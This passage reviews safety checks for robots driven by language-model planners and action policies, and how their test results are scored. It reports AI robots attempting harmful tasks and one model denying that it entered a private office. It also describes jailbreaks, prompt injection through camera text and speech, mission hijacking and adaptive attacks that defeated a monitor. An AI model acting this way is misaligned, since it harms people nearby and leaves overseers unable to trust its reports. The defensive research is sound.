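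Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that robots need safety checks separate from the model. Safety training inside a model usually improves its behaviour, but when it fails, nothing else stops the bad decision from reaching the motors. Developers can also test and update a separate check without retraining the robot. Kim and colleagues recommend several checks at different levels, because a collision filter cannot recognise that handing over a knife is dangerous, and a language model acting as judge can make mistakes or be fooled by an attack. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) also call for checks at several levels in *Beyond alignment*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* likewise recommends pairing its action model with a reasoning model above and safety controllers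 below.

The results from the real arm are the best argument for giving the policy some responsibility. The policy has the latest camera images, and it may be the last learned component that could notice a child's hand under the kettle. But recognising a visible hazard is different from judging why somebody wants hot water. It would be sensible to train the policy to avoid visible dangers and stop safely on demand, and to leave judgements about purpose and permission to checks that have access to the request and the speaker's identity. None of these studies tested that arrangement as a whole.

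Outside checks cannot always determine purpose either, because people often give no reason for a request. A rule about consequences, such as one against heating a stove with an animal on it, avoids this problem because it applies whatever the speaker intended. But an animal may jump onto the stove after the robot has left the kitchen, so something would have to keep watching the stove.

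## Which checks between planner and policy work, and against what?

Before a robot acts on a command, its software can check whether the step is possible, whether it is safe in this place, whether an authorised person asked for it, and whether the motion stays within limits. Each condition needs its own check, because a robot that gently delivers medicine to the wrong patient could pass every check except the one for authorisation.

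Several of these checks have worked well in their developers' own tests, but most of those tests used a correct scene description and a fixed list of commands. It is much less certain that the checks work well without those two conditions.

### Is the step possible?

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses about 250 lines of ordinary code to catch household plans whose steps are in an impossible order. The program keeps a record of where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which appliances are on. Each action has conditions. To pick something up, for instance, the robot must have found it and have an empty gripper. If a step meets its conditions, the program updates the record as though the step had worked, then checks the next one. A plan to find the mug, pick it up, find the knife and pick that up would fail at the fourth step because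 the gripper is still full.

The check uses no language model and took a median of 0.008 milliseconds per plan on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots. When it rejects a step, it returns the reason, and the planner rewrites only the unfinished part of that subtask. After a deliberate failure in simulation, this rewrite took an average of 1.18 language model calls, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for methods that rewrite the rest of the plan.

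Over 38 simulated tasks with four language models, the check blocked 206 actions. Bui and colleagues call these actions unsafe, but many were probably impossible instead, because the rules describe what an action needs to work. The share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points for a planner with no other safeguards. It rose by between 1.6 and 8.1 points for three more structured planners, but those gains were not statistically significant.

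On a separate benchmark of 305 household tasks, the check made the plans of two small models easier to execute but no more likely to be correct. For example, a plan can have its steps in the right order but still pick up the wrong mug.

The check has to rely on its own record of the robot's state. If a real gripper failed to grasp a mug, the record would still show the mug in the gripper until something reported the failure. The rules also don't cover danger, so the robot could place a power bank on a hot stove as long as it was holding the power bank and standing at the stove.

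### Is it safe here? One rule applied by hand

Whether a step is safe often depends on an earlier one, as when a robot picks up a knife and then approaches somebody. Temporal logic is a notation for rules about sequences like this. It adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic. The rule "never carry a knife within a metre of a person" becomes

G ¬(holding a knife ∧ person within 1 m)

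where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Suppose the robot plans to take a knife from the counter to the table, where somebody is sitting.

| State after each step | Holding a knife? | Nearest person | Rule kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Go to the counter | No | 3 m | Yes |
| 2. Pick up the knife | Yes | 3 m | Yes |
| 3. Go to the table | Yes | 0.6 m | No |
| 4. Put the knife on the table | No | 0.6 m | Yes |

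The rule allows the robot to hold a knife or stand near a person, but not both at once. The plan breaks this rule at step 3. Step 4 is acceptable, but G requires the condition to hold at every step, so the whole plan fails.

A program can do this with an automaton, which is a set of states and the moves between them. This rule needs only two states, "kept" and "broken". The automaton starts in "kept" and reads the plan one step at a time. If both conditions are ever true at the same step, it moves to "broken" and stays there.

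The logic is exact, but the result depends on the entries in the table. If the robot's sensors had recorded the person as 2 metres away at step 3, the same rule would have accepted the plan. The table also has only one row per step, so it omits anybody the robot passes between the counter and the table.

### How RoboGuard writes rules for a particular scene

Nobody can write every rule for every room in advance. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, therefore use a language model to derive specific rules from a few general ones. Their system, RoboGuard, works in five steps:

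1. Before the robot starts, its designer writes general rules in ordinary language and lists the robot's functions. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas.
2. As the robot moves around, it builds a scene graph, a map of places and objects with links that show which places connect and where the robot can reach each object.
3. A language model reads the rules and the graph and works out what each rule means here. If the graph contains a person, "do not physically harm anyone" may become "never go to person 1". The result, called a grounded specification, is a set of temporal-logic formulas that must all hold.
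4. A program translates the planner's proposal into the same notation and runs it through an automaton. If the plan obeys the formulas, it goes ahead unchanged.
5. If the plan breaks a formula, RoboGuard replaces it.

The paper describes the last step as finding a plan that follows the user's wishes as far as safety allows. However, the printed algorithm returns only the safety formulas, which state what the robot must avoid, and not a revised plan for the original job.

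The model that writes the formulas never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak cannot reach it directly. To test this, Ravichandran and colleagues used a GPT-4o planner that directs a wheeled robot to places and objects. They chose seven harmful goals, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person, and worded each in ten ways. They ran the 70 prompts on three simulated maps (a small indoor space, an office floor and an office park), for 210 trials per attack. With jailbreaks from RoboPAIR, the robot carried out unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it, and every safe task still went ahead with RoboGuard in place.

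Attackers who could read the scene graph and RoboGuard's formulas, and adapt their prompts to them, succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a real Clearpath Jackal robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. These results are strong evidence that RoboGuard works against jailbreaks of the planner, at least for a robot that mostly drives to places and inspects things.

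RoboGuard guarantees that a plan obeys the formulas, but not that the formulas are correct. On the office map, attack success rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the language model wrote the formulas without first reasoning through each rule. In one example without this reasoning, the model left out the rule about a person and banned the robot from a doorway that the robot only needed to keep clear.

The formulas also change as the robot explores. In one real-world trial, the user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The scene graph contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected someone and added them to the graph, RoboGuard blocked the plan to approach them. It would have no rule against approaching a person the robot failed to detect.

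### The route hidden inside "go to"

The command "go to the laboratory" gives the destination but none of the places on the way, so *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) expands each such command into a full route before applying the safety rule.

Das and colleagues tested their method on 28 hand-built cases. It exposed all 12 hidden hazards, accepted all 14 safe plans and rejected both openly unsafe ones. Because they built the 12 cases to contain hidden hazards, the results do not show how common such hazards are.

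RoboGuard and its planner were also run on 14 cases. In two of them, RoboGuard wrote the correct rule against entering a construction area, then accepted a plan whose only route went through it. The command named the laboratory, so the construction area never appeared in the text that RoboGuard checked. Five other cases produced no verdict because the planner described inspections in a format that RoboGuard's checker could not process.

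A robot may also have several routes to choose from. If two are equally short and one crosses the construction area, checking only the other doesn't show which one the robot will take. GARV can check every route the navigation software might take. It can also look for a safe route, but this protects people only if the robot then follows it.

Das and colleagues put a hazard on the shortest route in each of 30 simulated maps and tested three limits on detour length. GARV found a safe route in 72 of the 90 combinations and no safe route within the detour limit in the other 18. Deleting the forbidden place from the map and searching again gave the same results. GARV's added complexity is therefore more useful for checking all permitted routes at once, or for rules that depend on what the robot has already done, such as one that allows entry only after a checkpoint. The maps did not change during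 a test, and the tests used no physical robot.

Speed is a limitation of the language model that writes RoboGuard's formulas, not of the automaton that checks plans. The automaton took 0.54 milliseconds on average to check a listed plan and 0.69 to check the full route. Neither figure includes the language model's time, and Ravichandran and colleagues report its work in tokens (about 4,300 on the office map), not in seconds. A planner that issues a command every second, as Hi Robot's does, might have to wait for new formulas whenever the scene changes.

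### Commands that are dangerous or incomplete

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeGate, which starts with the user's command, before there is any plan. GPT-4o lists the hazards that could come from the action itself, the surroundings and the person the robot is helping, along with any important unknowns. Unlike text guards, which look only at wording, this analysis also considers the scene.

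An ordinary program then matches each hazard to a library of hand-written safety conditions and authorises the command, rejects it, or defers it to a person. For example, a request to take "the bottle" from the fridge to someone in the bedroom leads to a question, because nobody has said what is in the bottle.

If SafeGate authorises the command, it draws up a contract with three types of condition. For a robot carrying a knife, they might be:

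- an **invariant**, which must hold in every state: no person within a metre while the robot has the knife;
- a **guard**, which must hold before a particular action: the table is clear before the robot puts the knife down;
- an **abort condition**, which halts the robot: a child is in the kitchen.

Software tests the plan against this contract before the robot moves. During the task it tests guards and abort conditions before each action, and invariants and abort conditions afterwards. A violation halts the robot, and the planner cannot override the halt. No test runs during an action, so if a child ran up in the middle of a ten-second movement, the next test would come only when the movement ended.

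Obi and colleagues compared systems on a benchmark of 230 commands. SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones. RoboGuard accepted 39 unsafe commands and 62 safe ones. GPT-4o with only a written prompt accepted no unsafe commands but only 43 safe ones.

RoboGuard's 39% is hard to compare with the 2.3% in its own tests. In those tests, its developers tried to make a wheeled robot do openly harmful things, which RoboGuard's three general rules cover well. The SafeGate benchmark also covers manipulation and personal assistance, and RoboGuard cannot ask a question when information is missing. Obi and colleagues created both the benchmark and the first version of SafeGate's hazard library, which may favour their system.

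SafeGate was worse at deferring ambiguous commands for clarification. It deferred 28.3% of them, compared with 91.3% for the prompted GPT-4o. All these figures concern the decision to accept a command. For the invariants, guards and abort conditions, the paper describes real-robot trials only in general terms and gives no success rates.

### Did an authorised person ask for it?

An operator tells a delivery robot to carry a package from Desk A to Room 101. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a sign that gives the new destination as Room 103, and the planner redirects the robot there. The corridor is clear and the robot drives slowly, so a safety check would find no violation, even though nobody with authority chose Room 103. *AuthGuard-R* calls this "safety-compliant mission hijacking".

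The paper's defence begins before the robot sets off, when software turns the operator's request into a structured mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places, limits and times. The operator confirms the mission and signs it digitally. The planner can then propose anything, but a separate gate checks each action against the signed mission. The mission does not include Room 103, so the gate rejects the trip. If deliveries really have moved, the operator can sign a new mission.

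The gate also labels each field of an action with its source, instead of assigning one trust level to the whole prompt. The labels determine what each source may change.

| Source | What it may change |
|---|---|
| Authenticated operator | Ordinary mission fields, such as destination and object |
| Authorised supervisor | Approval of exceptional or high-risk actions |
| Trusted state estimator | The robot's recorded position and similar facts |
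| Camera text, speech, documents | Nothing in the mission; they only inform the planner |
| Planner | Nothing in the mission; it only proposes actions |

In the example, the list of permitted places is enough to catch the false destination. Provenance would matter more if the mission left a choice open, for example if the operator had approved both rooms but wanted to choose between them later. Room 103 would then be on the list, and only the provenance label would show that the choice came from a sign. The earlier rule about medicine labels would work in the same way.

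The researchers ran 120 trials on each of two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, giving them hostile text meant to change a signed mission. Claude proposed an unauthorised action in 23 trials and Qwen in 86, and the gate rejected all 109. The other 131 trials did not test the gate, because the planner proposed nothing unauthorised.

A perfect score is less surprising for this gate than for a language model, because the gate compares fields by fixed rules. But it can still enforce a mission that is written incorrectly. In an early run, the mission allowed the robot to return to base but omitted the condition that its battery must be low. The gate accepted a return the researchers had meant to forbid, and rejected it only after they added the condition.

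The researchers call their results preliminary. They have not yet connected the gate to a simulator, a ROS 2 system or a physical robot. To check whether it blocks legitimate work, they tried only seven harmless actions, and it accepted all seven. The paper gives formulas for the delay but no measurements.

The gate is reliable only if the signing keys are secure and the clock, the robot's position estimate and the software that turns a plan into fields are correct. It cannot detect that the operator's request was unwise or that somebody deceived the operator.

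The design also includes the tamper-evident log that the robot in the threat model lacked. Each record contains a code computed from the record before it, so changing one record alters every later code. Investigators can detect the change by comparing the final code with a signed copy kept elsewhere.

Permission for a task can still cover many different movements. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026), a paper on excavators, limits permission to one exact motion and rechecks it periodically while the machine carries out the motion.

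### What ROS 2 authentication adds

A gate achieves little if commands can reach the motors without passing through it. *AuthGuard-R* proposes placing the gate between the planner and the software that carries out actions, and protecting the connections with SROS2, the toolset for ROS 2's optional security features. If that software accepted commands only from the gate, neither a compromised planner nor an intruder on the network could command it directly.

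Like any sender check, this does not detect a bad command from a genuine sender, and it relies on nobody having stolen the keys.

The robot also needs a rule for when the gate fails. If the robot fell back on the planner's raw commands, an attacker could bypass the gate by crashing it. *AuthGuard-R* recommends that the robot then refuse ordinary actions but keep a few emergency ones available, such as stopping or calling for help. However, this lets an attacker who can crash the gate interrupt every delivery.

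### Is the motion within limits?

The last check before the motors works on numbers instead of commands. A control barrier function expresses a physical limit as a value B, which is zero or more when the robot is in a safe state and negative when it is not. For a gripper near somebody's hand, B could be the distance between them minus 10 centimetres. In the version that *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) describes, each step must satisfy

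B(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × B(now)

where γ sets how quickly the robot may use up its safety margin. Suppose γ is 0.25 and the gripper is 30 centimetres from the hand, so B is 20. After the next step B must be at least 15, which means that the gripper may come 5 centimetres closer. At 14 centimetres from the hand, B is 4 and the gripper may advance by only 1 centimetre. As long as the hand stays still and the measurements are right, the gripper slows down as it approaches and never crosses the 10-centimetre line.

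When the policy's action would break this condition, a filter replaces it with the closest action that doesn't. The filter's calculation does not use the command, so it also covers policies that ignore their plans.

A filter of this kind can keep a robot safe but leave it stuck. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that when an obstacle blocks the arm's path, repeated small corrections may hold the arm at the obstacle's edge without leading it around. Its method keeps the safety limit fixed and adds a preference for movements that go past the obstacle and back to the task. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) instead filters a whole action chunk at once. In one real-world example, its filter steered an arm around a bottle and let it complete the task.

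*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites research that extends control barrier functions to semantic constraints, which depend on what the objects are as well as where they are. A filter that enforces these constraints also needs a way to identify the objects correctly.

Other limits apply to the whole task, such as how many times the robot may retry or which rooms it may enter. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes runtime governance, which combines permission checks before a task with a monitor that runs during it. The monitor checks for excessive force or speed, forbidden zones, repeated retries, failed steps and people who come too close. If it finds a problem, it can pause the robot, return it to an earlier safe state or request human input.

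In simulation, the system intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began and detected 61.3% of the violations that arose later. It detected only 24.8% of violations in which people came too close.

The last two figures are weak evidence of how well real sensors would work. Qin and colleagues gave each type of environment a sensitivity setting, and the simulated monitor detected violations with roughly that probability. When they raised the setting from 0 to 1 for every type, detection rose from 0% to 96.4%. The monitor responded to nearby people only in the profile for shared spaces, one of four that the simulation chose at random. The simulation's design therefore almost guaranteed a detection rate of about 25%.

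The comparison with other designs does not depend on the exact settings. Versions that only checked permission at the start, including an imitation of RoboGuard, detected none of the later violations. (The real RoboGuard examines each new plan as the scene graph changes, but it does not monitor the movement itself.)

### When the scene description is wrong

Suppose somebody is sitting at the table, but the robot's scene description leaves them out because the camera missed them or an attacker changed the data. Suppose the robot then plans to bring a knife to the table.

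SAGE's check accepts the plan because the robot can pick up a knife and reach a table. The temporal-logic rule also accepts it because the nearest person appears to be 3 metres away. RoboGuard writes no formula about a person who is not in its graph, and GARV confirms a route on the same faulty map. SafeGate might still reject the plan because of the knife, but it cannot account for the missing person. AuthGuard-R accepts the plan if the operator asked for the knife. Authentication confirms only that the scene description came from the right program.

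Combining these checks does not solve the problem if they all rely on the same scene description. In RoboGuard's tests, the planner and the guard used the same scene graph. Some attackers could read it, but none falsified it. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised description would lead to incorrect formulas. The risk is realistic, since false facts about the scene changed nearly all of DeepSeek's plans in the planner-integrity experiments.

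A signed mission protects against some false descriptions. If a false report that Room 101 is closed leads the planner to choose Room 103, the gate rejects that choice because it doesn't match the signed destination. The protection fails when the robot is wrong about its own position. If it mistakes Room 103 for Room 101, the gate approves the delivery and the package goes to the wrong room.

A motion filter with its own depth sensor could hold the arm back from the person at the table even though the scene description shows an empty chair. If the filter took its distances from that description, it would make the same mistake as the planner. For this kind of error, one independent measurement is more useful than several further checks of the plan.

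### When the command is free text for a learned policy

Most plan checks depend on predicting what a command will do. The function call "goto(hall)" has a defined effect, so a program can work out its conditions and possible routes. But when the command is a sentence such as "make some room next to her", the effect is undefined and the robot's movements depend on how a learned policy responds to the words and images.

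SAGE's rules need an action and an object from a fixed vocabulary. GARV needs a list of every route and event that an action could produce, and nobody can write out such a list for a vision-language-action model (VLA). Ravichandran and colleagues leave VLAs to future work and expect VLAs to need their own guardrails.

AuthGuard-R can reject a sentence if its object or place is unclear, which is cautious but loses some of the flexibility that makes free text useful. The paper's proofs assume that the fields accurately represent what the robot will physically do. OpenVLA-OFT violated that assumption when it fetched its usual object even though the instruction named a different one.

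SafeGate's first stages already work on ordinary sentences, so they could check a user's request in a robot with a learned policy. Its later stages predict the state of the room after each action, so they would need a reliable model of the policy's behaviour. The developers did not test such a model.

Fixed wording for each skill, as in *Pixel*, is a partial solution. Qin and colleagues suggest a similar design, in which each call from the planner starts a learned policy and a gate can check the call first. The gate could approve "pick up the scissors" before the arm moves, but it could not confirm that the arm picks up the scissors rather than the knife beside them, so the system would also have to check the result.

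Authentication and distance limits need no change for free-text commands, because neither depends on what the command means. Developers have already added motion filters to VLAs, as the examples above show. But if the policy picked up the knife, a distance filter would let the robot carry it across the room as long as the arm stayed far enough from people.

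## How far do the test results apply to robots in use?

An attack success rate applies to a robot in use only to the extent that the test resembled that robot's model, surroundings and likely attackers. Most tests so far differ from real use in at least one of these respects. They often ended with text output or a simulated movement, and many used planners that newer models have since surpassed. Results from late 2026 suggest that current planners behave well in written answers, but that these answers poorly predict what the planners do when they control a robot.

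### What the rate counts

Researchers set the attacker's goal at different points between the command and its consequences, so an attack success rate can measure something other than hijacked plans or hijacked outcomes.

| Where the test stops | What counts as success | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision in text | The model gives the attacker's answer | "Proceed" in the photographed-sign tests |
| Written plan | The plan contains the attacker's step | The notes beside the plastic fruit |
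| Simulated action | The simulated robot carries it out | The drone that landed on debris |
| Physical motion | A real robot carries it out | The jailbroken robot dog |
| Harm | Somebody is hurt, or something is damaged | Researchers use dolls and toy objects instead |

Suppose one paper reports a 90% attack success rate for written plans and another reports 5% for the motion of a real robot. The 5% may be more serious, because the written plans might never have moved a robot. Nobody can convert one rate into the other without running the same attacks on the same robot.

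Harm also depends on where the robot is. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* points out that "move forward" may be safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person. A test that scores only the command gives both cases the same score.

For a robot in use, the quantity of interest is closer to

injuries per year = attacks per year × share that move the robot as intended × share of those movements that hurt somebody

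The experiments estimate only the middle term, at best. The first term depends mostly on who can get near the robot, so a robot in a locked warehouse may be less of a risk than one in a hospital lobby, even if its planner is easier to fool.

### No false alarms in 20 commands

If a guard flags none of 20 harmless test commands, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. A guard with a false-alarm rate of f has a (1 − f)²⁰ chance of flagging none of the 20, which is 5% when f is 13.9%. At that rate, a household robot that receives 50 harmless commands a day would refuse about seven of them.

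For n trials without a failure, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 35 | 8% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

AuthGuard-R tested its gate on seven harmless actions, and RoboGuard's perfect result on a real robot came from 35 prompts. Both results are encouraging, but the tests are too small to rule out failure rates that would matter in daily use.

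The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what the robot will encounter. Ten wordings of one request don't count as ten independent requests, nor do RIPA's 100 runs of one hostile text count as 100 independent attacks. A developer who wants a lower limit needs to test more kinds of command as well as do more runs.

### Benchmarks that also score useful work

A guard that refuses everything gets a perfect security score, so some benchmarks also count the harmless work that a robot still accepts. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 590 pictures with one harmful and one harmless goal. Five existing datasets supplied 500 of the pictures, and the researchers generated the other 90, five for each of 18 kinds of harm, from crushing a hand to secretly recording a room. They based these kinds of harm on industrial safety standards, accident reports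 and Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

The model answers each goal with "okay" or "deny", and no robot moves. The security rate S is the share of harmful goals that do not get through, averaged over four published attacks. The utility rate U is the share of harmless goals that the model accepts. A harmonic mean combines them:

score = 2 × S × U / (S + U)

A model that either refuses everything or accepts everything scores zero. When S is 65% and U is 100%, the score is 78.8%.

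Those figures are for Google's ER 1.6 planner with RoboGuard on the generated pictures, and the score makes the defence look stronger than it is. One of the four attacks still succeeded 94.4% of the time, and an attacker can choose that one. The table shows the average attack success rate and the strongest attack for RoboGuard and for a protective prompt written by Google researchers.

| Picture set | Prompt: average | Prompt: strongest | RoboGuard: average | RoboGuard: strongest |
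|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID (manipulation) | 10.3% | 31.0% | 15.8% | 37.0% |
| RoboVQA (long tasks) | 52.0% | 100.0% | 51.3% | 96.0% |
| RH20T (contact with objects) | 48.5% | 100.0% | 54.3% | 99.0% |
| Robo2VLM (spatial questions) | 5.0% | 12.0% | 16.5% | 29.0% |
| PhysicalAI-AV (driving) | 45.5% | 100.0% | 36.5% | 98.0% |
| Generated pictures | 43.3% | 93.3% | 35.0% | 94.4% |

Attack success rates depend heavily on the choice of pictures and goals. The same attack on the same undefended planner succeeded 29% of the time on Robo2VLM and 99% on RH20T. Readers can therefore conclude very little from a gap of 20 or 30 points between two papers that use different models, attacks and scenes.

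Attack success rates also need to be compared with how often the model accepts harmful goals without any attack. For ER 1.6, that was about 11.6% of the time. One of the four attacks succeeded only about 9% of the time across the six sets, so stating the harmful goal plainly worked slightly better. Including such a weak attack in the average makes every defence look stronger.

In tests by RoboGuard's developers, on a robot it was built for, RoboPAIR succeeded in 2.3% of trials with RoboGuard in place. Yeke and colleagues adapted RoboGuard to unfamiliar scenes shown in still pictures, for which they had to supply the scene graph and list of functions. RoboPAIR then succeeded in 15% to 53% of trials, depending on the pictures. They also found that words such as "violently" could disappear when the system translated a request into function calls, which removed the sign of danger.

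In the harmless half of the benchmark, the planner accepted every goal in all six sets with RoboGuard, but only about 94% without it. A guard that can only block commands should not raise that share, so something else in the setup presumably changed too. The paper reports a standard error of zero for the perfect scores, although a true refusal rate of 3% would be compatible with 100 acceptances out of 100.

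The harmful goals are also blatant by design. The researchers asked the model that wrote most of them for unmistakably malicious goals. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about implied harm, such as the request to heat the stove where the cat lies.

Other benchmarks measure different things. SafeAgentBench tests whether a planner handles hazardous tasks safely, but Yeke and colleagues note that it does not test attacks and defences. Google's ASIMOV is a family of tests. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, presents the second version, which tests whether models recognise physical danger, for example that a box may be too heavy to lift or that a child should not be handed hot coffee. ASIMOV-Agentic includes tests of whether models refuse to make unsafe tool calls. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which Google DeepMind released as open source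 on 10 November 2026, tests resistance to jailbreaks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). A planner that recognises physical danger could still fail the jailbreak test, because recognising a danger does not guarantee a refusal.

In their survey of the safety of vision-language-action models, Li and colleagues list standardised evaluation among the open problems and say that safety benchmarks have not kept pace with what the models can do.

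### When the attacker adapts

RoboJailBench tests every defence against the same ready-made attacks, which it can store and replay. This makes the comparison fair, but it favours the defenders because nobody revised the attacks to suit a particular defence.

In an adaptive test, the testers know how the defence works and revise their attack when it fails. The result means little unless the testers report what they knew, how many attempts they had and how often their best attack succeeded. Adapting the attack made little difference against RoboGuard but defeated the monitor that compared DeepThinkVLA's written plan with its actions.

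Repeated attempts matter even when the attacker learns nothing from them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

EconoTimes reports that Google puts the jailbreak resistance of Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, at 99.5%. If that meant each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 39%. Real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse every version of one request and accept most versions of another, so repeated attempts help an attacker only with the second.

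Failed attacks are easier to notice on a robot than in a private chat. A hospital, for instance, might lock out a user after three refused requests. A lockout gives less protection if the attacker has practised on another copy of the same planner, so testers who make only a few attempts should report whether they could rehearse.

### Older planners and newer ones

Several of the experiments used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and the backdoored car used models with seven to nine billion parameters. Planners have since become much better at operating robots. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not operate a robot dog by itself and got stuck trying to connect to it. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at all the tasks that people had completed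 in the earlier experiment. They add that language models are still far from solving robotics.

An attacker who hijacked the older model would have gained little, because the model could not get the robot to do anything. Low execution rates in older studies may be partly due to this kind of inability, so they could understate the risk with a current planner.

The organisation Robocurve published RoboHarm, a newer test on real hardware, on 18 September 2026. Its researchers gave control of two-armed robots to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the action policy MolmoAct2, and asked for five dangerous tasks, including stabbing a doll and putting a screwdriver in a toaster. Downing (2026) reports in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* that the researchers used no jailbreaks.

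*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the researchers divided the trials evenly, each model had 20 attempts at each task, so that model would have refused that task every time, and the other 14 combinations of model and task would have produced two refusals in total.

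Press reports of this test present the 97% figure differently. Downing's headline says the arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time. That cannot be the rate for all the trials together, because 22 refusals in 300 trials leave at most 278 attempts, or 92.7%. Leong (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times*, writes "up to 97%", which suggests the highest of several rates. That headline gives no denominator for the 17 and does not make clear whether the arm struck in 17 trials or 17 times in one.

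RoboHarm measured how models responded to plain requests, so its figures are not attack success rates. They show that an attacker may not need to defeat a model's safety training if the model rarely refuses. The models also controlled the arms themselves, so a robot with a separate planner might respond differently.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, first in text and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings and were much less safe. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

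Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. An investigator therefore could not rely on the robot's account of its actions, which is another reason to keep a log that the planner cannot edit.

The researchers designed these situations to bring out failures, and they say the failure rates do not reflect real-world rates. The tests also did not include attacks on the robot. The comparison is still relevant to RoboJailBench and every other test that checks only text output, because a model can give the right written answer about knives and toddlers and then fail to recognise either one through a camera.

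Bhamidipaty and colleagues also cite work in which Astra, a general model, outperformed leading vision-language-action models at manipulation. If general models replace action policies, some robots may no longer pass a written command from one layer to another, where it could be checked.

### Demonstrations and recorded incidents

In August 2026, a team called BT6 presented what it calls kinetic prompt injection at Black Hat USA, a security conference. In a Russian news report, *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, Antipov (2026) says the team used a Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, with Google's ER 1.6 and ER 2 planners. The hostile content entered only through the robot's standard camera and microphone. Speech near the robot changed its behaviour in one demonstration, and a QR code did so in another.

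If this account is right, the demonstration used a current planner and covered the whole path from a physical robot's camera to its movement, which the published experiments had not. But Antipov gives no number of trials and no success rate. The headline says that the robot attacked a person, while the article describes aggressive behaviour and mentions no injury. Presenters can choose the room, the wording and the moment, so the demonstration shows that an attack is possible but not how often it would work.

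BT6 sorted the failures into three classes. The robot might move in ways that conflict with its task or safety rules, treat the attacker's content as if it came from the operator, or ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands. The third class strengthens the case for a stop mechanism that bypasses the planner.

The team also reported ordinary software flaws in the robot, some of them in its wireless updates.

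The real incidents behind RoboJailBench's list of harms include adverse events in robotic surgery, the death of a factory worker in Michigan and a lawsuit by a Tesla worker who says a robot knocked him unconscious. None of these is a known attack through a robot's language input. The Waymo car that passed a school bus acted on a mistaken answer from a remote assistant. These incidents give no basis for estimating how often people attack robots with hostile text. They also don't rule such attacks out, because without a reliable log a successful attack could look like an ordinary malfunction.

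### What Google discloses about its robots

Parada describes November's Gemini Robotics 2.5 as Google's most capable vision-language-action model, with better dexterity, reliability and safety in real-world environments. EconoTimes reports that the system picked and packed parts with a 96% success rate in a pilot with Mercedes-Benz. That rate measures ordinary work with nobody interfering.

The 99.5% jailbreak resistance that Google announced at the same time applies to Gemini 4 Argon, so a factory cannot use it to predict how the action model would respond to a harmful command. The factory would need a test of the action model itself, or of the complete robot with its planner, filters and stop button.

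Google also limits who can use some of its models. With the July generation, it opened the ER 2 planner to developers but offered the action models only to early-access partners (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). This makes it harder for attackers to practice on the action models. It does less to protect a robot that combines ER 2 with someone else's action policy, and it keeps most independent researchers from using the models that companies are deploying. Much of the evidence on action policies therefore comes from models that anyone can download, such as OpenVLA and π0.5.

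Limited skill still hinders robots in some harmful tasks, though less so as they improve. The website gmagazine reports results between 32% and 92% for the July action model on tasks that need several fingers.

### Standards and law

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. One part of its 2025 edition covers the robot itself, and another covers complete applications and work cells. Yeke and colleagues note that the standard grew out of conventional automation but that its principles still apply to robots with language models. The 2025 edition also addresses cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety. The standard does not cover household robots.

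The EU's Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. Where the risks call for it, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. Machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space. Engineers can draw the movement space on a floor plan, but defining the task is much harder for a robot that accepts any sentence. This gives manufacturers a reason to prefer a fixed list of skills or a signed mission.

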